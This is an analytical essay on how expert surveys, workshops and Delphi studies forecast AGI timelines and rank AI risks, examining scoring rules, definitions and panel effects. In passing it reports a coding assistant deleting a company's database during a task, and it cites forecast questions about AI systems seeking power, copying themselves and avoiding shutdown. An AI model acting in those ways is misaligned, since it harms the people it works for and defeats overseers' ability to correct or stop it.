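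The first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. There were no more differences between the answers of experts in the four professions than one would expect from chance. This is surprising because company researchers in the interviews saw a much clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. But the interviews covered a narrower subject, and only about a quarter of LEAP's industry members worked at the leading companies, so the average could easily have hidden a difference between those companies and everybody else.

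Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median date for a milestone doesn't show either. Even if every expert named the same median year, each might still think the event could easily come decades earlier or later.

The experts disagreed widely in their forecasts about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

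### The 2050 and 2047 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates panellists gave for AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates depend on a strict definition of AGI and on an easily missed condition.

To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. An AI that was better than nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but worse than a good film editor would not qualify, nor would one that its developer used privately and never sold.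 Excluding private systems could matter if companies keep their best research systems for themselves, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected.

Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system existed. The median estimate was 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median answers were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

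The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying 80 per cent by 50 per cent gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at around 2057. Reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" are thus about seven years too early. This calculation is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

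The 2047 date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical tasks, so its match with the superforecasters' 2047 date is a coincidence.

The same wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

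This scale measures how much AI will matter, so a high level is not a prediction of disaster. When asked about the next 20 years, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Many panellists who think AI could matter as much as electricity or agriculture evidently expect its effects to be good.

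Panellists also predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the progress the panel had expected by December had already happened.

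### How a share of votes became a probability

The 2025 white paper originally misreported one of the results most likely to attract attention. It gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23 per cent, but the experts had not been asked for that probability. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into days or weeks.

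Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. Their answers are predicted vote shares, which are different from probabilities. For example, a political analyst who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win.

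Take an invented panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance. If it happens, the panellist expects 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it and vote "rapid". If it doesn't, 15 per cent will vote "rapid" anyway, because people interpret the scenarios differently. The expected share of votes is

$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.225$$

or 22.5 per cent. This panellist's correct answer is almost exactly the published figure, but the panellist's belief in rapid progress is less than half of it.

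We can't work backwards from the 23 per cent to a belief either, without knowing how the panel would vote. Under the same voting assumptions, it corresponds to a belief of about 11 per cent. If only 70 per cent of the panel would vote "rapid" when it happened and 5 per cent when it didn't, it corresponds to about 28 per cent. The two numbers are sure to be equal only if the whole panel would vote correctly.

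The pseudonymous blogger titotal, following up a complaint by another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, showed that the best answer also depended on the scoring rule. LEAP penalised the squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. If it had penalised the absolute error, the invented panellist should have answered 15 per cent, the share in the more likely of the two futures. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so the average mixes answers to different questions.

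The institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question, saying they wanted something they could score in 2030, when the panel's vote will be indisputable even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been. Karger added that even someone who would vote "rapid" whatever happened can give a useful forecast of the panel's opinion. The researchers also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

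The first argument is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to leave out the direct question. As titotal suggested, the institute could ask panellists for their own probability of rapid progress, and then for the share of the panel they would expect to vote "rapid" if it happened. The vote forecasts could be scored, and the probabilities would show what experts believe. The third argument is fair for the white paper as a whole, and titotal accepted it, but only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and this was the one readers were most likely to quote.

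The AGI question in Wave 8 still relies on a panel vote, but experts estimate the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids the worst of the confusion. An expert who is sure that AGI will arrive before 2100, and fairly sure that most panellists will recognise it, can give a high probability even if 40 per cent would vote against.

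## Workshops and Delphi studies that rank risks and uncertainties

Governments and companies often want to know which of many AI risks to deal with first, so many expert exercises produce a ranking instead of a probability. Organisers have to make more choices for a ranking than for a forecast. They decide what goes on the list, which items are similar enough to merge, what experts should rate them on, and how to combine the ratings. Any of these choices can move an item such as loss of control up or down the ranking, even if no expert changes their mind.

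### A workshop on AI and crime

In February 2019, UCL held a two-day residential workshop on how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes how the workshop produced a ranking. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 people from private companies.

The organisers wrote the first list of crimes, using examples from research, news reports and fiction, and participants could add their own. Groups of four to six people then sorted the crimes on four criteria: the harm to victims or society, the criminal's profit (money, or another aim such as causing terror or ruining a reputation), how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat.

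For each criterion, a group placed sticky notes on a grid of 16 squares, arranged in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the least worrying crime on the far left and the most worrying on the far right. This method, a simplified "Q-sort", saves people from arguing about the exact order of the items in the middle. But a full grid always has exactly one crime in the worst column, no matter how serious the 16 crimes are.

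After the workshop, the organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes they thought similar (such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones") and averaged the groups' scores. This left 18 crimes. After putting the four criteria on a common scale, they gave each crime an overall score:

$$\min(\text{achievability} + \text{difficulty of defeat},\ \text{harm} + \text{profit})$$

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how bad it would be. The smaller sum becomes the score, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are fairly high. For example, suppose crime X scores 0.5 on the first sum and 4 on the second, while crime Y scores 1.5 on each. The organisers' rule puts Y first (1.5 to 0.5), but adding the two sums would put X first (4.5 to 3). Caldwell and colleagues say it was unclear how to weight the criteria and that readers should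 treat the result as a rough guide.

Fake audio and video ranked highest. The other crimes in the top group were the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The news article *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reported that experts had ranked fake content as the most worrying use of AI for crime or terrorism.

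The workshop was about criminal uses of AI, and its briefing called artificial general intelligence a distant prospect, so the 18 items it ranked did not include an AI system escaping human control. The ranking therefore can't show that experts fear deepfakes more than an AI takeover. Even if a takeover had been included, it would probably have ranked low, because the scoring rule gives a low score to any threat that participants think is hard to achieve, however much harm it would do. For example, using AI to crash financial markets scored high for harm and profit but low for achievability, and ended up in the middle group.

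Caldwell and colleagues think that current events, including worries about election interference, also partly shaped the ranking. During the workshop, The Guardian reported on a new text generator whose creators thought it might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers cite this story to help explain why AI-written fake news seemed so achievable. When experts and newspapers agree about a danger, the experts may have got some of their concern from the newspapers.

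### Scenario workshops and "critical uncertainties"

Scenario workshops rank factors that could shape the future, such as how capable AI becomes or whether countries cooperate. Participants suggest factors, and a facilitator merges the duplicates. Participants then place each factor on a grid, with its importance on one axis and their uncertainty about how it will turn out on the other. Factors that rank high on both are called "critical uncertainties". The organisers choose different outcomes for these and describe the world that each combination would produce. Important factors that everyone considers predictable, such as an ageing population, stay the same in every scenario.

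The UK Government Office for Science built five scenarios for AI in 2030 in this way and published them in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its critical uncertainties were the capability of AI, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and international politics. Even two possible outcomes for each would give 32 combinations, so the office had to judge which five to write up. The scenarios ranged from "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to "AI Disappoints", and the office did not assign them probabilities.

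People can easily mistake the most uncertain factor for the most likely danger. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, a common measure of uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 50 per cent. Suppose everyone at a workshop gives a 95 per cent chance that AI increases fraud, a 50 per cent chance that countries sign an AI treaty, and a 2 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI. The treaty would rank as the most uncertain of the three, although the increase in fraud is the most likely.

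| Event | Probability | Uncertainty, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases fraud | 95% | 0.048 |
| Countries sign an AI treaty | 50% | 0.250 |
| Humans lose control of AI | 2% | 0.020 |

The treaty is the most uncertain of the three, fraud is the most likely, and loss of control would do the most harm. Loss of control might not be ranked as a critical uncertainty, because everybody is fairly sure that it won't happen. If half the participants instead gave it no chance and the other half 40 per cent, their disagreement would probably move it into the top corner of the grid. An item's position on the grid doesn't show which kind of uncertainty put it there, or what probability anyone had in mind.

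When workshop participants name "safety" as a critical uncertainty, they think safety matters a great deal and can't tell whether it will turn out well or badly. Researchers can also rank uncertainties by how much resolving each one would change a forecast, but that requires probabilities, which the grid doesn't collect.

### Scores for impact and likelihood

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as who builds advanced AI and how suddenly it arrives. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, which made over 15 million combinations. The researchers tried to keep every combination instead of selecting a few critical uncertainties.

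They then asked people from universities, AI companies, government and online forums on AI safety to rate each condition for its likelihood and for its impact on security and stability. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found too speculative to judge with confidence. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
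|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (AI abruptly becomes far more capable) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems seek influence | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Failures of AI systems are the dominant risk | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Advanced AI comes from the US or EU | 0.20 | 0.78 |

A fast takeoff, the condition closest to an intelligence explosion, ranked first for impact but 33rd for likelihood. A writer could cite the impact ranking to show that experts are alarmed about an intelligence explosion, or the likelihood ranking to show that they are calm. Multiplying the two scores puts the arms race first and a fast takeoff about tenth. Kilian and colleagues averaged the scores instead, so an impossible event with the greatest possible impact would still score 0.5.

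The likelihood scores can't be probabilities, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 0.66 to 20–40 years and 0.43 to over 40 years. Advanced AI can arrive for the first time in only one of these periods, so probabilities would add up to at most 1, but the scores add up to 1.51. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to judge each condition separately and to think of the task as ranking, not prediction. The 0.65 for influence-seeking AI therefore shows only that experts thought it more likely than a fast takeoff and less likely than the failures in the fifth row, not that they saw a 65 per cent chance of it.

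### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. They designed it to let experts exchange reasons, as in a discussion, without the most senior or most talkative person dominating.

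Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They took their list of 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The study had three rounds:

1. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings.
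2. In October, they saw charts of everybody's ratings, along with the anonymous explanations, and could change their own answers.
3. In November, they did the same again with the results of the second round.

Each expert rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones.

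To rank the risks, Saeri and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated each risk's mean severity. These were the top five under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
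| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little.

The item closest to loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", was not in the top five. Yet the experts gave it about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than they gave false information, which ranked fifth.

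### How the same answers produce two rankings

Two invented risks show how this can happen:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 35% | 15% | 3.4 |
| Risk B | 35% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 2.8 |

To get the mean for risk A, multiply each level by its probability and add the results:

$$1(0.05) + 2(0.15) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.35) + 5(0.15) = 3.4$$

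Risk A will very probably do substantial harm or worse. Risk B may well come to nothing, but it has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 15 per cent for A. A therefore ranks first by mean severity, while B ranks first by probability of catastrophe. Statisticians call this change in order a rank reversal, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind or making a mistake.

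Averaging severity levels also gives the step from level 4 to level 5 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2. On the study's scale, a level 1 financial loss is under $10,000, a level 4 loss is between $100 million and $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion. If a level 4 outcome costs $5 billion and a level 5 outcome $500 billion, the expected loss is about $77 billion from risk A and $126 billion from risk B. Risk B should come first for an official who wants to prevent disasters, though A should probably come first for one whose job is to reduce everyday harm.

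AI pursuing its own goals probably resembles risk B more than most of the other items do. Some panellists wrote that AI systems have no goals of their own, while others wrote that such a failure could quickly become catastrophic. Ranking by mean severity tends to put a risk like this below one that nearly everyone expects to do moderate harm.

The order in the study also depended on several other choices:

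- Web readers may see a different order from readers of the paper. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, sorts the risks by catastrophe unless the reader changes the setting. This moves weapons and cyberattacks above competitive dynamics. (The page describes the figure as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic", but it is an average of the probabilities they gave.)
- With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals. Environmental harm, which had not been in the top five for severity, was now level with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12 per cent.
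- All the experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5. False information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI was 8th on this list but 20th for severity.

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. The most popular choice got about twice that, so no single risk dominated the panel's choices.

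### Why 21.5 per cent is not the chance of a takeover

The 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 covers ten kinds of harm, any one of which meets the study's definition of "catastrophic". More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion in which nobody died, a total surveillance state, the collapse of democracy around the world, or human extinction. How much of the 21.5 per cent, if any, stands for extinction can't be determined from the answers.

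The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial with six experts, because some AI risks already appeared to cause more damage than that each year. This made the scale more sensible but left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

"Dangerous capabilities" is also a broad item, covering systems that can deceive people, design weapons, hack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a human criminal, a system with the wrong goals or an accident. Two panellists gave examples that fit the definitions but are nothing like a takeover. One cited the extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine. The other, writing about AI pursuing its own goals, described a coding assistant that deleted a company's database while carrying out a task.

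In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and the AI experts' median estimate for 2030 was 0.35 per cent. The Delphi panel's threshold was about 1 million deaths or a large enough financial loss. The same person could therefore give 21.5 per cent in the Delphi study and 0.35 per cent in the tournament without contradiction.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining these probabilities into one total, because the categories overlap and the events could influence each other.

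The total could be almost anything. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

If all 18 were different names for the same disaster, the chance would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for an overall probability, and it cannot be calculated from the separate answers.

Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT research group behind the study, told MIT Sloan that the findings were "incredibly worrisome" because people would treat risks at that level as intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. The comparison is fair if the Delphi estimates are roughly right, but they are averages of the opinions of people who chose to take part, without the decades of accident records that aviation engineers can use to check their estimates.

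### Who took part and what Delphi can correct

The team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other experts, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Other panellists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, and there is no response rate for them. To qualify, people needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

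The panel therefore consisted of specialists in AI risk, many of whom may have been worried before they entered the field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts. Adding anonymous rounds cannot correct this, because the method only helps panelists learn from each other.

Another problem is that experts rate only the risks they know, so the ranking compares scores from different groups of people. At the start, 125 people claimed expertise on AI pursuing its own goals, 68 on competitive dynamics and 34 on environmental harm. If environmental specialists are more inclined than other specialists to worry most about their own subject, environmental harm will rank higher for that reason alone. Asking everyone to rate every risk would avoid this, but many ratings would then come from people who knew little about the subject.

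The panel also shrank, with 214 of the 272 experts (79 per cent) completing all three rounds. Drop-out can be mistaken for agreement. Suppose eight of ten experts put a risk at 10 per cent and two put it at 60 per cent. The mean is 20 per cent. If the two worried experts leave because they are tired of being outnumbered, the mean falls to 10 per cent and the panel appears to have reached a consensus, although nobody has changed their estimate.

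Anonymity does help limit the influence of dominant speakers. In the crime workshop, each small group had to agree on one arrangement of the sticky notes, so a confident participant could have decided the group's scores, and no dissent would have appeared on the grid. A Delphi panellist answers alone and doesn't know whether an opposing comment came from a famous professor or a junior analyst.

A Delphi study can leave some pressure to agree, because participants who see a chart of everyone's answers can tell when theirs is unusual. Saeri and colleagues reduced this problem by not requiring consensus on severity and by publishing the full spread of probabilities. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially from dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. This is some evidence that the panel did not simply conform. It also means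 that the 17 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals is an average of very different opinions. The study's data are public, so other researchers could compare the first and last rounds to see how much the discussion changed the experts' answers.

Experiments on simpler questions give Delphi moderate support. Forecasting researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. But many of these experiments used students, often with questions whose answers the researchers could look up. The results suggest that anonymous feedback is usually better than a meeting, but they can't show that Delphi produces accurate estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe.

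The method also does not correct a badly divided list. Worries about false content were split between three of the 24 items: false information, disinformation campaigns, and the loss of a shared reality. Disinformation campaigns were among the top concerns of 22.1 per cent of the experts, and the loss of a shared reality was among those of 21.6 per cent. If these two had been a single item, between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent would have chosen it, depending on how many experts picked both. Unless the overlap was very large, the combined item would have ranked first, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

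Loss of control was split across several categories in a similar way. A panellist who feared it could have given a high rating to AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency, or the risks of many AI systems interacting. A panellist who feared it but disliked the suggestion that machines have goals might have given the first of these a low rating. A future study could include an item worded only as "humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems" and have every panellist estimate the probability that this happens by a given year.

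## Ranking uncertainties by how much an answer would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's method ranks open questions about AI by how much learning the answer would change the probability a person assigns to catastrophe. Scenario workshops use grids instead.

### Value of information

Take an invented forecaster who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance that some question, such as whether an AI system will escape from its developer by 2030, turns out to have the answer "yes". A "yes" would raise the forecast to 30 per cent, and a "no" would lower it to 5. The expected shift is the size of each move weighted by its probability:

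$$0.20 \times |30 - 10| + 0.80 \times |5 - 10| = 4 + 4 = 8 \text{ points}$$

If $U$ stands for the catastrophe and $c$ for a "yes", the general formula is

$$P(c)\,|P(U \mid c) - P(U)| + P(\text{not } c)\,|P(U \mid \text{not } c) - P(U)|$$

This is the simplest version of a question's "value of information". It counts rises and falls alike because they would otherwise cancel out. The two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one (0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5 = 10), or the forecaster is being inconsistent.

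A high value shows where evidence would matter to this person, but not how likely the catastrophe is. Every question has a value of zero for somebody who is 90 per cent sure of disaster and whose forecast no answer could change, and also for somebody who is certain that AI is safe.

Improbable events also get low values, even when they would change the forecast a lot. If the same forecaster gave an event a 2 per cent chance, and would raise their forecast to 60 per cent if it happened, the expected shift would be only about 2 points. An official choosing which warning signs to monitor might care about that event more than its rank suggests.

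Percentage points work badly for people who start from very low probabilities. A sceptic who goes from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent has doubled their estimate but moved by only a tenth of a point. The institute therefore measures each move from an old forecast $p$ to a new one $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

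It weights the two values of $D$ by the chances of "yes" and "no", as before, then divides the result by the value of a perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. The invented forecaster's question scores about 14 per cent of that maximum.

### Questions from 24 interviews

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this measure to look for good warning signs of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would change that probability considerably. Most chose events for around 2030, 2050 and 2070, each building on the last. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a "conditional tree".

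The team found its experts through its funder and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The interviews produced a list of 75 questions. Eight superforecasters scored them, spending about a minute on each. The team used these scores, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter set. The same superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, not necessarily the ones interviewed, answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25 per cent and the experts put it at 16.8 per cent.

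These are some of the scores, as average percentages of the maximum:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without any human intending it, and the world's response barely reduces the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
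| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is huge, experts find AI hard to make safe, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

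Superforecasters mostly looked for evidence of actual harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to make capable systems safe. If no aligned general AI existed by 2070, the experts would become more worried, but the superforecasters would on average become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built general AI at all.

The experts' 2030 questions averaged 0.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 5.9 per cent for the later ones. So even the people most worried about AI didn't expect the next few years to change their forecasts much.

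The exact order means little, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' second-placed event ranks that high because of one person, who gave it a 0.5 per cent chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. That answer scored 25 per cent of the maximum, while the other seven people's answers averaged about half a per cent.

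The superforecasters' scores for the 2030 questions also changed a great deal between the quick round and the longer one two months later, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the two sets. In the quick round, everyone who scored the question on deep learning revenue gave it no value, but in the longer round it came second among the 2030 questions. Scores for the questions with later deadlines were much more stable.

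McCaslin and colleagues also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make forecasts. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions with deadlines around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

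The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the same superforecasters' quick scores had helped to select the 13 questions, whereas the team picked the ten for their popularity. People also enjoy forecasting things unrelated to extinction, such as whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, a question that scored zero. The result is still useful to a government that pays for forecasts, because it suggests that the questions with the most forecasters would rarely change anybody's mind about extinction.

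### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In its other study, the institute examined whether better questions could bring sceptics and worried experts closer to agreement. In an "adversarial collaboration", people with opposing views agree on what evidence would settle their dispute and look for it together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with opponents who talked past each other, according to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*.

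Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how they brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. (The eight superforecasters in the conditional trees survey had taken part in this project too, so the two studies are not independent.)

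The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which they had to summarise the other's position. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The project produced about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising.

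They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement was only partly due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

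In a final survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side put them, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the deadlock. As in the 2022 tournament, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, and added that many separate things would have to go wrong. Concerned participants replied that survival also requires many things to go right. They trusted theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

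Such projects often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34 per cent said that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that they had not, and 41 per cent said that it was complicated.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition of catastrophe excludes many outcomes that most people would call an AI takeover. If AI systems seized power permanently but kept eight billion people alive, in comfort or in misery, the forecast would resolve as "no catastrophe". Someone who thinks such a takeover is likely could therefore still honestly put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent.

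This affected at least one forecast, when a concerned participant lowered their figure because they had come to think a takeover was more likely to leave survivors. So the group's median isn't its estimate of the probability of losing control of AI, and a fall in the median doesn't necessarily mean that people felt safer.

But the groups might still have disagreed under a broader definition. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 1 per cent among sceptics and 32 per cent among concerned participants. That question leaves out a takeover without mass death, so nobody knows how far apart the groups were on loss of control itself.

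### The questions that mattered to each side

These were each group's three most valuable questions with a 2030 deadline. The figures are medians calculated separately for each column, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Group | Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
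| Sceptics | Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Sceptics | Will an AI have intentionally swung or heavily influenced a democratic election by itself? | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Concerned | Will three of five named AI safety researchers have halved their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Concerned | Will major powers have been at declared war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
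| Concerned | Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down? | 25% | 25% | 23% |

Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade those colleagues. Trust between the groups was also uneven, since concerned participants would pay some attention if superforecasters became more worried, while the median sceptic would ignore it if the safety researchers changed their minds.

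Several popular topics had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4 per cent a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

The last question in the table was the best one for reducing the disagreement. It asks whether METR or a similar evaluation group will find that leading models can do all three things outside a controlled environment. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. For the median pair, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That is about one point of the roughly 20 that separated the two groups.

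Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 1-in-200 chance of ever being persuaded to raise it to 20 per cent, because 1/200 of 20 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. Anyone with such a low forecast is in effect predicting that they will never see strong evidence of danger. Most of the expected narrowing therefore has to come from concerned people becoming less worried.

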